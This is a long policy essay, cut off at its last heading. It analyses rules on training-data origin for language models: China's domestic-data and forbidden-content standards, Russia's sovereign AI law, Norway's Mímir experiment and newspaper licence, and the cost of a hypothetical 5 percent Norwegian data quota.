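The standard began as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), a draft by TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in an introductory note that the draft would require Chinese providers to use more foreign-language material, which would make it the opposite of a local-content rule.

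The draft called for data from domestic and foreign sources to be "reasonably matched". A regulator could have used this wording against a developer with too little foreign data as easily as against one with too much. The draft also called for several sources in each language, "such as Chinese, English", which may have encouraged the translators' reading. But the matching rule concerns where data comes from, so a developer could add a lot of foreign data from Taiwan and Hong Kong without adding any in a foreign language.

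Later versions of the rule make the translators' reading hard to defend. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) applies the rule only "if it is necessary to use foreign corpora". SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft from May of that year, requires developers to match foreign data with domestic data. The final text has more even wording but keeps the condition, so developers can comply without using any foreign data, which a rule meant to bring in foreign material wouldn't allow.

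(The change from "matched" to "combined" has no significance. The Chinese text, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), has the verb *dapei*, to pair or combine, where the English translation has sometimes one word and sometimes the other.)

A companion standard on training data, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day. It requires developers who use foreign data for pretraining or fine-tuning to include a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same batch. An earlier draft, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), had no such rule in its requirements on using data,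 so the drafters added it later.

China's rule is harder to get around because it applies to each batch. French radio stations can save French songs for quieter hours because the regulator looks at their average over a month or more. If a data rule also used an overall average, a developer with ten equal batches could reach 30 percent domestic data by filling three with domestic data and seven with foreign data, but those seven would fail under the Chinese rule.

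Neither standard defines a batch. Engineers usually use the word for the group of examples that a model processes between two adjustments to its parameters. But the companion standard requires developers to label batches and keep them separate, which suggests much larger blocks of data.

### The bar on sources with too much forbidden content

The rule before clause 4.1.2, unlike that clause, sets a numerical limit. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must test a random sample of it for "illegal and unhealthy" information. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect anything from that source. The developer must test again after collection and apply the same limit.

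The category covers 29 types of risk. Some, such as pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement, would worry regulators in many countries. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image.

This bar probably excludes foreign sources more often than domestic ones, because mainland websites already operate under Chinese censorship. It can therefore raise the domestic share of training data without any new Chinese text. Official media should pass easily and so make up a larger share of the remaining data.

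The limit applies to whole sources, so whether a developer can use an article may depend on how the data is packaged. A Taiwanese news site might have 100,000 articles, 6,000 of which the authorities would regard as separatist. If a developer collects directly from the site, the site fails the test and the developer loses the other 94,000 articles too. But if the site makes up 1 percent of an otherwise acceptable open dataset, its forbidden articles are 0.06 percent of the total, and the developer can use the dataset and filter out those articles individually.

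Developers must filter all their data. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Chinese regulators therefore have a fairly exact test for forbidden content but only a qualitative standard for domestic content.

### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by not following it. The standard gets most of its force from a separate legal duty. Providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise the public must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

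The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure. The company submits a safety assessment report, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and information about its training data. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service, and then the national office does its own review. A company that fails can change its documents or its model and apply again.

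In 2024, TC260 told providers to base the assessment report on its requirements, and SAMR and SAC wrote the 2025 standard partly to support filing. A developer that ignored the standard would therefore risk being unable to launch its service.

Companies that only connect their product to a model that has already gone through filing must register the product, but they don't have to submit a safety assessment report. The rule on domestic data affects them only through the model they use.

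Filing is now routine, with 748 services completing it between April 2024 and the end of 2025 and regulators registering another 435 applications or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures cover only successful filings, so they don't show whether officials ever rejected a service because of its data mixture or asked for more domestic data before approving it. Most of these filings probably came before the standard took effect, though TC260's 2024 document already contained a version of the clause.

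CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts of SAMR and SAC's final standard are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. Their doubt seems more relevant to the rules on personal information and copyright than to clause 4.1.2, which developers can easily satisfy. Most Chinese services have mainland users who write in Chinese, so their developers have commercial reasons to use plenty of mainland text anyway. The clause may therefore resemble South Korea's screen quota in 2006, when most cinemas probably wanted to show more Korean films than the quota required.

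Because the wording is vague, developers can't know in advance what an official will consider reasonable. A cautious developer might therefore add more domestic data than it thinks is good for the model. Officials could also tighten the rule without rewriting it.

### Russia's condition and its removal

Russia's Digital Development Ministry published a draft law in mid-March 2026 that created two categories of AI model, "sovereign" and "national". A model could qualify for either only if Russian citizens and companies directed all the work on it, did that work in Russia and trained it entirely on Russian data.

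This amounted to a 100 percent training-data requirement, but only for models that sought the status. In that respect it was more like Canada's film certification, which gives a production access to certain benefits, than a quota that every broadcaster must meet.

More than 150 experts took part in the public discussion, which ended on 15 April. *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs*, by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, summarises their objections. Rosneft, the state oil company, called the requirement technically unworkable because open sources had too little relevant Russian-language data and nobody had yet built the necessary computing infrastructure. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry and two business associations said that no model operating in Russia would qualify, since all relied on foreign components and open datasets.

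The government could address the objection that no current model qualifies by giving developers a few years to adapt. A delay wouldn't fix a lack of text, though, unless someone produced or digitised more. The shortage would be worst in fields where Russians rely on foreign sources, such as programming documentation and much recent science. Russian is a major language, so Rosneft's objection would apply even more strongly to almost any smaller country that tried the same thing.

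These companies had an interest in cheap access to the best models and expected the bill to raise their costs. But the ministry could easily check their claim that no model would qualify, and the government soon gave way.

According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, the June version of the bill removed the requirements that models be trained only on Russian data and that all developers be Russian citizens. An industry source told the news outlet RBC that the model from the state bank Sberbank would now qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. The government removed the data condition altogether rather than lowering the required share from 100 percent to, for example, 20 percent.

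The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in two days, on 7 and 8 July, as reported in Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, explain the conditions that remain:

- The developer must be a Russian company, which means that Russian owners hold at least half of its capital.
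- A sovereign model may have only components made by a Russian developer, while a national model may include foreign ones under an open licence.
- The developer must process users' queries and store data in Russia, in data centres that belong to Russian companies.
- The model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The third condition doesn't restrict what data a model is trained on, so a model trained mostly on American web pages could meet it if the servers were in Moscow. The condition on components could conceivably restore the old rule if officials decided that a training dataset was a component of a sovereign model. That seems unlikely, because the law defines these models as computer programs and a dataset isn't part of the program.

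The government can offer financial and other support to developers of models with this status and reserve some uses for the models, beginning with state information systems. According to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the support includes access to training data. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to "mark" Russian AI so that the state could support it and encourage its use in critical areas.

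Taxpayers will therefore bear some of the cost. Authors may too, because the law lets developers train on publicly available copyrighted works without permission. This makes Russian text cheaper to use but gives developers no reason to prefer it to foreign text.

The president had not yet signed the law when Thotahewage and Tarasenko wrote on 20 July. Its main provisions were due to take effect on 1 September 2026, and the government's power to reserve uses for sovereign and national models was due to take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems already using other large models by the March date would be exempt until 1 September 2032, as long as they process and store their data in Russia.

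### What an official could check

The records that China requires would help any government audit where training data came from. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China require developers to keep the page address of each document from the web. For data from other organisations, developers must record the dataset's name and supplier and keep the contract or licence. Assessors then check the source information on at least 1,000 items for each type of source.

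If these records are accurate, China could check a numerical quota fairly easily by estimating the domestic share from a random sample. If 30 percent of the documents in a corpus are domestic, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an answer within about three percentage points of that, even if the corpus contains a billion documents.

A rule like Russia's first draft would be much harder to check, because a sample can't prove that a corpus contains no foreign data. If one document in a thousand is foreign, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of missing all of them:

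*chance of finding none = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

In a corpus of a billion documents, the official would have missed a million.

Counting documents can also mislead. If half the documents are domestic and average 500 tokens, while the foreign ones average 1,500, the domestic share is 50 percent of documents but only 25 percent of tokens. The Chinese standards don't specify whether the share of documents or the share of tokens has to be reasonable.

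The records show where a developer found a text, which may not be where it originated. For example, a mainland website can carry a translation of an American news story. Developers can also generate text with a language model. When they use such text for fine-tuning, the companion standard requires them to record which AI service and version produced it, but not to classify it as domestic or foreign. A developer in China could therefore use a model trained mostly on English text to write a large amount of Chinese text, and might reasonably call it domestic.

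Another rule in the companion standard makes origin harder to trace. Each source must supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. If every web domain counts as a separate source, a developer could take its Chinese text from at most 100 websites, which is hardly practical for a large model. SAMR and SAC may have meant that each kind of source must supply 1 percent. If not, developers would have to treat a whole collection of websites as one source, and an assessor who checked only the collection as a whole might not notice how much of it was foreign.

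Even perfect records describe only the data the developer chose to show. An official would need other evidence, such as training software logs, to confirm that the model learned from that data in those proportions. This is especially difficult when a company fine-tunes someone else's model, because it may not know what data the original developer used. In 2024, TC260 required such companies to use a model that had already gone through filing, but the final standard doesn't include that rule.

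The conditions that Russia kept on ownership and data centres are easier to check than the one on values. Company registers show who owns the developer, and an inspector can visit the data centre. The Association of European Businesses had objected that phrases such as "high moral ideals" and "the strong family" aren't legal categories, and the government still has to approve a procedure for deciding whether a model complies with the values condition.

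China has gone further in turning its political requirements into tests. Its standard calls for at least 50 questions on each type of political or discriminatory content, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all the listed risks. An official with a test account can check this without knowing what is in the training data. A government that mainly cares about the answers its citizens get from a model may therefore find it simpler to regulate those answers than the training data.

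## Norway's digitised library and the test of what its books add to a model

China and Russia wrote rules about where developers' training data should come from. The Norwegian government has instead collected Norwegian text itself, asked researchers to measure how much it improves a model, and bought the right to train on part of it.

### A library scanned for readers

Norwegian publishers must give the National Library copies of what they publish, a duty known as legal deposit. The library began digitising its whole collection in 2006. It has now scanned almost all books in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the newspapers ever published in the country, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). Taxpayers fund the library. Its operating grant for 2026, which covers much more than digitisation, is NOK 954.5 million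 (about US$93 million), according to *Statsbudsjettet 2026* (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet, 2026).

The library scanned its books to preserve them and let people read them. It has an agreement with Kopinor, which licenses the use of published works on behalf of authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) reports that people in Norway can read about 400,000 copyrighted books and similar publications online, all from 2005 or earlier, but can't download or print them. In 2025, Kopinor paid individual rights holders about NOK 6.8 million in money from the library.

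When language models arrived, Norway had already scanned its books, which is the slow part of building a training corpus. A country that hasn't done this would have to start there.

The agreement on reading didn't cover training, though. In November 2023 rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their works in generative AI. The culture ministry asked the library to find out what those works contributed to a model, so that any negotiations could be based on evidence. The library ran the project, called Mímir, with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and they had six months to complete it.

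### How the experiment worked

De la Rosa and colleagues built two corpora. The smaller had 40 billion words from the web, public documents, computer code, and books and newspapers that were out of copyright or openly licensed. The larger had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from copyrighted books and 9 billion from copyrighted newspapers.

They then trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each:

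- Four core models. Two started from scratch, one on each corpus. The other two started from Mistral 7B, a finished model from the French company Mistral that had learned mostly from English text.
- Nine models that took the core model trained from scratch on the smaller corpus and trained it further, each on a different selection of copyrighted works, such as newspapers or fiction.
- Four models that fine-tuned the core models on nearly 5,000 instructions with good answers.

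All 17 took 28 tests, which the researchers grouped into nine skills. Each skill gets a score from 0 to 100, and the total is the sum of the nine. This table shows the core models, with the original Mistral model for comparison:

| Skill | From scratch, smaller corpus | From scratch, larger corpus | From Mistral, smaller corpus | From Mistral, larger corpus | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
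| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 77.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 58.9 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 36.0 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 31.5 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 10.1 |
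| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| **Total** | **414.0** | **441.8** | **480.3** | **483.0** | **448.0** |

For models trained from scratch, the larger corpus raised the total score by 28 points, or 6.7 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive or negative), summarisation and Norwegian language. World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points, which may be less than some people hoped a nation's books would add.

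For models that started from Mistral, the larger corpus added less than 3 points. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), the project's technical report, calls the difference very small and says more testing is needed to see whether it is statistically significant. Starting from Mistral instead of from scratch added 66 points for models trained on the smaller corpus. On these tests, starting from a free foreign model added more than twice as many points as using the larger corpus, which included copyrighted works.

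De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model that starts from Mistral has already learned from a great deal of text, so adding more may bring diminishing returns. Or Mistral's training data may already have included similar material, which nobody outside the company can check.

There is some evidence that foreign developers have used Norwegian books. In July 2026, researchers at two Norwegian institutions reported finding books by 27 Norwegian authors, almost all fiction, in Books3, a dataset that developers used to train several models, including Meta's Llama. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* notes that Books3 includes 21 of the 47 volumes in one popular series by Margit Sandemo. But these books are a tiny part of Norwegian literature, so diminishing returns seem the more likely explanation.

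Further training on either corpus made the original Mistral model much better at summarising and at Norwegian, but lowered its scores for world knowledge, reading comprehension and truthfulness. A training-data requirement could cause this kind of displacement, though the corpora also contained text in other languages, so the Norwegian text may not have caused the decline.

### What else was in the larger corpus

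The larger corpus had 42 billion more words than the smaller one, but only 27 billion of those came from the copyrighted books and newspapers. The other 15 billion came mostly from web pages, Wikipedia articles and computer code, much of it not in Norwegian.

The researchers added this text to keep the ratio of Norwegian to other languages constant, so when they put in more Norwegian, they also put in more English, Swedish, Danish and Icelandic. That is a sensible way to build a model, but it means the 28-point gain can't all be credited to Norwegian authors and journalists.

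Every core model trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on the smaller corpus went through it about three times and those trained on the larger one about twice. Part of the gain could therefore have come from more varied text of any kind.

The summarisation scores give a reason for doubt. The larger corpus raised summarisation by 8.6 points, but none of the nine models given further training on copyrighted works alone improved at it. Even the one trained on all the books and newspapers fell slightly, from 32.5 to 31.9. Either the other 15 billion words produced much of the improvement, or books and newspapers help only when mixed with other text. A model trained on the smaller corpus plus those 15 billion words could have settled this, but the researchers didn't train one.

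### Newspapers, non-fiction and fiction

The nine further models are the best evidence on which kinds of writing help. This table shows six of them, beside the model they all started from:

| Skill | Starting model | Newspapers | All books | Non-fiction | Fiction | Norwegian originals | Translated books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 72.2 |
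| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 48.0 | 55.4 | 48.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 33.4 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 43.6 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 28.7 | 27.5 |
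| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 62.2 |
| **Total** | **414.0** | **440.4** | **427.3** | **427.4** | **408.2** | **427.9** | **409.5** |

Newspapers did best of these six because of large gains in just two skills, translation and Norwegian language. The translation tests include translating between Norway's two written standards, and the language tests cover commas, grammatical errors and idioms. Professionally edited news could plausibly teach a model to use commas correctly.

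The other three models combined newspapers with books. Newspapers with non-fiction scored 441.0, the highest of all nine models. Newspapers with Norwegian originals scored 436.8, and newspapers with all books scored 435.6. Adding books to newspapers therefore barely raised the total score on these tests or slightly lowered it.

These nine models were trained for 10,000 more steps than the model they started from, about 16 percent longer. Some of their gains may come from the extra training alone, so it is safer to compare the nine with each other than with the starting model.

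### Why fiction lowered the score

The total score fell by 1.4 percent after training on fiction. De la Rosa and colleagues describe this as the only decline, but their scores also show a 1.1 percent drop after training on translated books.

The fiction model produced the most varied text of all 17 models but was the weakest of the nine at grammar and punctuation. Nasjonalbiblioteket calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, who has written very long novels with hardly any full stops. A model that learned from Fosse's novels could score lower on a punctuation test because it had picked up his style.

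Fiction and translated books got the two lowest totals, but repeated training on the same text may have hurt those models more than anything about novels or translations did. The researchers gave each of the nine models the same amount of training, so they had to repeat the smaller collections more often. Fiction (5.3 billion words) and translated books (4.7 billion) were the two smallest, and the models went through them more than five times, compared with about twice for newspapers.

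Translated books are probably fiction more often than Norwegian originals, so the same effect may partly explain the gap between the two. But the model trained with translated books got the best common-sense score, perhaps because the researchers had adapted that test from an English one.

The design of the tests matters at least as much. Nasjonalbiblioteket acknowledges that it had no proper way to assess creativity in Norwegian, which often requires human judges, and that the tests may suit commercial and routine tasks better. The score for variation and readability measures repetition, sentence length and long words, so it can't be used to distinguish good fiction from bad fiction with a large vocabulary.

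The models also trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,200 Norwegian words. These were too short to hold a whole chapter of most novels, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on books helps a model sustain a plot or a long argument.

The total gives all nine skills the same weight. If variation had counted three times as much, fiction would have raised the total. A ministry that used the published total to divide money among authors would be paying novelists partly for how well their books teach a model punctuation.

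### The effect of 5,000 instructions

Fine-tuning on the 5,000 instructions raised the total score of the model trained from scratch on the smaller corpus by 31 points, slightly more than the gain from using the larger corpus. It took about 14 hours of graphics processor time, compared with about 50,000 to train each of the two models from scratch. Part of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning what kind of answer the test questions required, rather than from better Norwegian.

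Fine-tuning also reduced the larger corpus's advantage from 28 points to 13. For the models that started from Mistral, the advantage shrank to half a point. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that copyrighted text may matter less as fine-tuning datasets grow.

These results come from models that are small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also scored each model by its best result across several phrasings of a question. Differences of a few points could be chance. The finding that copyrighted text helps a model trained from scratch seems fairly reliable, but the exact ranking of books and originals doesn't.

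### What newspapers get paid

The researchers had planned to release the smaller corpus and the models trained on it. The results changed how some rights holders saw their text, and they demanded a new reading of the agreements that allowed the release. The researchers then removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones.

On 19 December 2025 the library signed an agreement to pay NOK 45 million (about US$4.4 million) a year, adjusted for inflation, to train AI models on Norwegian newspapers. That is about a third of what the state's book-purchasing schemes cost in 2020. If the library uses about as much newspaper text as Mímir did, it pays roughly NOK 5 per thousand words each year.

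Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026) sets the terms for using copyrighted material to train Norwegian language models. The library can't use text until a year after publication, and the agreement leaves out photographs, magazines and the trade press. Newspapers can withdraw their work from future training. If so many withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library can renegotiate or leave the agreement.

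Only the library and, in some research projects, Norwegian universities can train on the newspapers. The library can't pass the text to anyone else unless they have permission from the rights holders, but it can give away the finished models, even for commercial use. The licence's two main restrictions are that users mustn't deliberately recreate the training material or run services that mainly replace the newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026).

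In September 2026 Kopinor included the NOK 45 million in a record payment to rights holders, as Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reports. The newspapers' association was ready to distribute the money in November, according to Mediebedriftene's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026).

Kopinor and the library have also agreed on terms for books, but the government's 2027 budget proposal includes no money for them. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of Kopinor, a publishers' association and a non-fiction writers' association complain to the culture minister that the government is abandoning its project halfway. They argue that books offer long connected texts, complex reasoning and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack, and that books would undoubtedly make a Norwegian model far better.

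Mímir's tests don't support so strong a claim, because adding books to newspapers in the training data barely improved the results. They don't refute it either, because they couldn't measure most of the qualities the three organisations mention. The government could reasonably pay for a better experiment before paying for the books.

### Norwegian text on a Google model

In May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) announced Borealis, a family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's open model Gemma 3. At first the copyrighted newspapers played only a small part. According to the card for one of the smaller models, National Library of Norway's *borealis 1b*, its fine-tuning data differ from the fully open version's only by 10,000 tasks based on newspaper text.

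On 10 August the library launched a new set of models, the first to use copyrighted newspapers in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. It released a preview of a larger second-generation model on 21 August (NbAiLab, *Borealis 2 26B-A4B (Preview)*, 2026).

In the commentary *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) complains that Norway paid for the text but the underlying model is Google's. Nygård-Hansen still considers Borealis an important step, but thinks Norway is a long way from real digital sovereignty.

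Mímir suggests that the library was technically right to build on an existing model, since the models that started from Mistral scored far higher than those trained from scratch. But that choice is hard to reconcile with the newspaper agreement, whose preamble objects that global technology companies have largely built their AI on the illegal use of creative works. A later clause says the agreement doesn't affect any training that the library's underlying models have already had. The library therefore pays for the Norwegian newspapers it adds, but the agreement gives rights holders nothing for any of their work that Google may have used.

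### Sharing the text or building the model

Quebec's government has asked its national library to build a public bank of data in French and Indigenous languages. The plan emphasises sharing data more than the Norwegian newspaper agreement does, but a public bank still needs permission to include copyrighted works. Beaudoin and colleagues also want Quebec to adopt a strategy for culture and AI and gain more control over the cultural data it helps produce.

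The National Library of Norway's *Freely available documents from Norwegian state institutions (Målfrid 2026)* (2026) describes a corpus that anyone can use, with about 2.6 billion tokens from 720 government web domains. It includes about 3 million tokens in three Sami languages, a tiny amount, but a useful one for languages with so little text online.

The case for giving local text to every developer depends on which models people use. Kopinor and the two associations themselves say that foreign models have the Norwegian market to themselves. If so, Norwegian text in those models would reach far more people than the same text in Borealis. The state also wouldn't have to keep up with companies that spend far more on computing. Once the library has prepared a corpus, letting another developer copy it costs almost nothing.

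But foreign companies would then profit from work that Norwegian taxpayers paid for, and could sell the result back to them. The newspapers would also want much more than NOK 45 million for a licence open to any company in the world, because some of those companies compete with them for readers. Free text would not guarantee better Norwegian either, because developers could ignore it, just as library users can ignore the books that the state buys.

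Teigland (2026), in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, written for Norway's language council, argues that the Nordic countries should develop their own models because they are a small market for the technology giants and their interests don't always match the companies'. The small market is a reason to doubt that companies would spend much on Norwegian, but it is also a reason to give them the text, since they are unlikely to pay for it. Sharing data does less to address the difference in interests. CENL, which represents Europe's national libraries, warns that public institutions without a national alternative risk depending on foreign systems. A model like Borealis reduces that risk even though it began as Google's, because the library can keep running its own copy whatever Google does next.

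The newspaper agreement allows a compromise. If a company gets permission from the rights holders, the library will help provide it with the prepared text. A foreign developer could then pay the newspapers directly, and its only public subsidy would be the scanning and cleaning.

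## A 5 percent quota worked through for one large model

Norway has digitised more of its literature than most countries, but its books and newspapers still contain little text compared with what a large language model is trained on. To see how little, suppose Norway required that at least 5 percent of the text used to train any model offered there be in Norwegian.

Apertus, the open Swiss model, is a convenient test case because its developers documented its training. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text in languages other than English. A 5 percent quota would be 750 billion tokens.

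### How often the model would reread the same books

The protected books and newspapers that de la Rosa and colleagues collected for the Mímir project come to about 26 billion words. At an assumed 1.5 tokens a word, that is 39 billion tokens, so the developer would have to repeat them many times to reach 750 billion. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the formula:

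*repetitions = quota share × total training tokens ÷ unique local tokens*

Here that is 0.05 × 15,000 billion ÷ 39 billion, or about 19. The model would read every book and newspaper article 19 times.

Norwegian web pages would help a developer meet the quota. The two web crawls in Mímir's smaller corpus contain 28.2 billion words, but some of these are Swedish, Danish, Icelandic or English. The table shows the results if half or all of the words are Norwegian. The last column gives the largest corpus that would satisfy the quota if the developer trained on each Norwegian text at most four times.

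| Norwegian text available | Unique tokens | Readings needed for 15 trillion | Largest corpus at four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected books and newspapers | 39 billion | 19 | 3.1 trillion |
| The same, plus half of the web crawls | 60 billion | 12 | 4.8 trillion |
| The same, plus all of the web crawls | 81 billion | 9 | 6.5 trillion |

These numbers assume 1.5 tokens per word. At 2 tokens per word, the same books and newspapers would need 14 readings instead of 19. A quota counted in tokens therefore rewards a developer for splitting Norwegian words into more pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in Norwegian. Counting words or characters would be better.

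Portugal would have a similar problem to Norway's. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese web text. If Portugal had the same 5 percent rule and didn't count Brazilian text, a developer would have to train the model on that collection 18 times.

### How many readings help

The usual rule of thumb for repeating training text comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. As Sedova and colleagues summarise it, training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text, further passes help up to about 16, and the gains end at about 40.

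Sedova and colleagues use the same study's formula for the declining value of repetition:

*value of r readings = 1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c))*

The value is measured in readings of new text, and c is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If c is 15, four readings are worth 3.7, nine are worth 7.2 and 19 are worth 11.5. With 19 readings, the developer would use enough computing to train on 750 billion tokens of Norwegian and get the benefit of about 450 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a formula of this kind has a ceiling. If c is 15, no number of readings is worth more than 16.

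The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that repetition can't do any harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times. Where they could make the comparison, about a quarter of the models trained on repeated text predicted unseen text worse than a model that had read the same text once. They also estimated how many passes it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

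*passes = 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24*

The larger *Apertus* model has 70 billion parameters and about 214 training tokens per parameter, so the formula gives just under ten passes. This is a large extrapolation, because the largest model used to develop the formula had 361 million parameters.

All of these estimates assume that the model trains on its whole corpus repeatedly. Under a Norwegian quota, 95 percent of the text could still be new, which makes a big difference. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues mixed a scarce type of text with a plentiful one. In the main experiments, they limited the German text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and added as much English as the models needed. The models predicted German best when they had trained on the German text as many as 15 to 20 times. The new English text apparently kept them from simply memorising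 the German.

Nineteen readings would be near the top of that range, and nine to 12 would be below it. But the models in these runs had at most 805 million parameters, and larger models memorise more easily. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that a model with 50 million parameters did better on mathematical text with 16 readings than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight readings beat 16 in all 12 pairs of runs, with half the training. (The scarce text made up 80 percent of their mixture, so its repetition probably did more damage than it would at 5 percent.)

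Chai and Xiong found that the best number of readings falls as models grow only if the amount of text stays the same. With a billion tokens of text, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of ordinary web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at about four. Norway's supply of old newspapers can't grow with the models, so a fixed percentage would become harder to meet well.

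The results for small models may carry over to larger ones, because the ratio of local-language tokens to parameters is similar. Norway's books and newspapers would give the larger *Apertus* model about 0.6 unique Norwegian tokens per parameter. One of Sedova and colleagues' models had between 0.1 and 1.9 German tokens per parameter, depending on the run.

On this evidence, a 5 percent quota would probably still improve the model's Norwegian, but the last several readings would add little and use computing that could go to new text. A strict limit of four readings would shrink the corpus to about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of its actual size, and that would almost certainly harm the model more than the extra readings would. Lowering the quota would be much better. At 1 percent, the developer could keep all 15 trillion tokens with about four readings of the books and newspapers.

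Better training methods could relax the limit slightly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

### What more Norwegian does to other languages

Developers have long worried that each added language makes a model worse at the others, because a model has limited capacity. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* tested this with models of 3 billion parameters. English always made up 40 percent of the training text, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When the other languages had their natural proportions, the models predicted English equally well no matter how many languages were included.

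When the researchers gave small languages more than their natural share of the training data, the model's error in predicting English rose by about 1 percent, and it also got slightly worse at the other languages. A quota for Norwegian would similarly raise one small language far above its natural share. But the researchers attribute the decline to low-quality web text in very small languages, so edited Norwegian newspapers should do less harm.

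Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, calculated how much more computing it takes to add languages to a model without making it worse in the existing ones. Going from, say, 50 languages to 200 takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens, or about 3.8 times the computing. Going from 50 to 51 would take only about 2 percent more computing. The number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of languages because training on one language can improve a model in another, and Swedish and Norwegian are among the pairs that benefit most.

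Theory also suggests that the number of languages isn't the main problem. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents words and sentences needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that adding languages in later training generally helped or made no difference, and that it helped languages with little text most. Only the smallest model got slightly worse, on one of two tasks.

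A large model can therefore learn Norwegian with little loss of performance in its other languages. The main burden of the quota is the 711 billion tokens of repeated text.

### Cheap ways to comply
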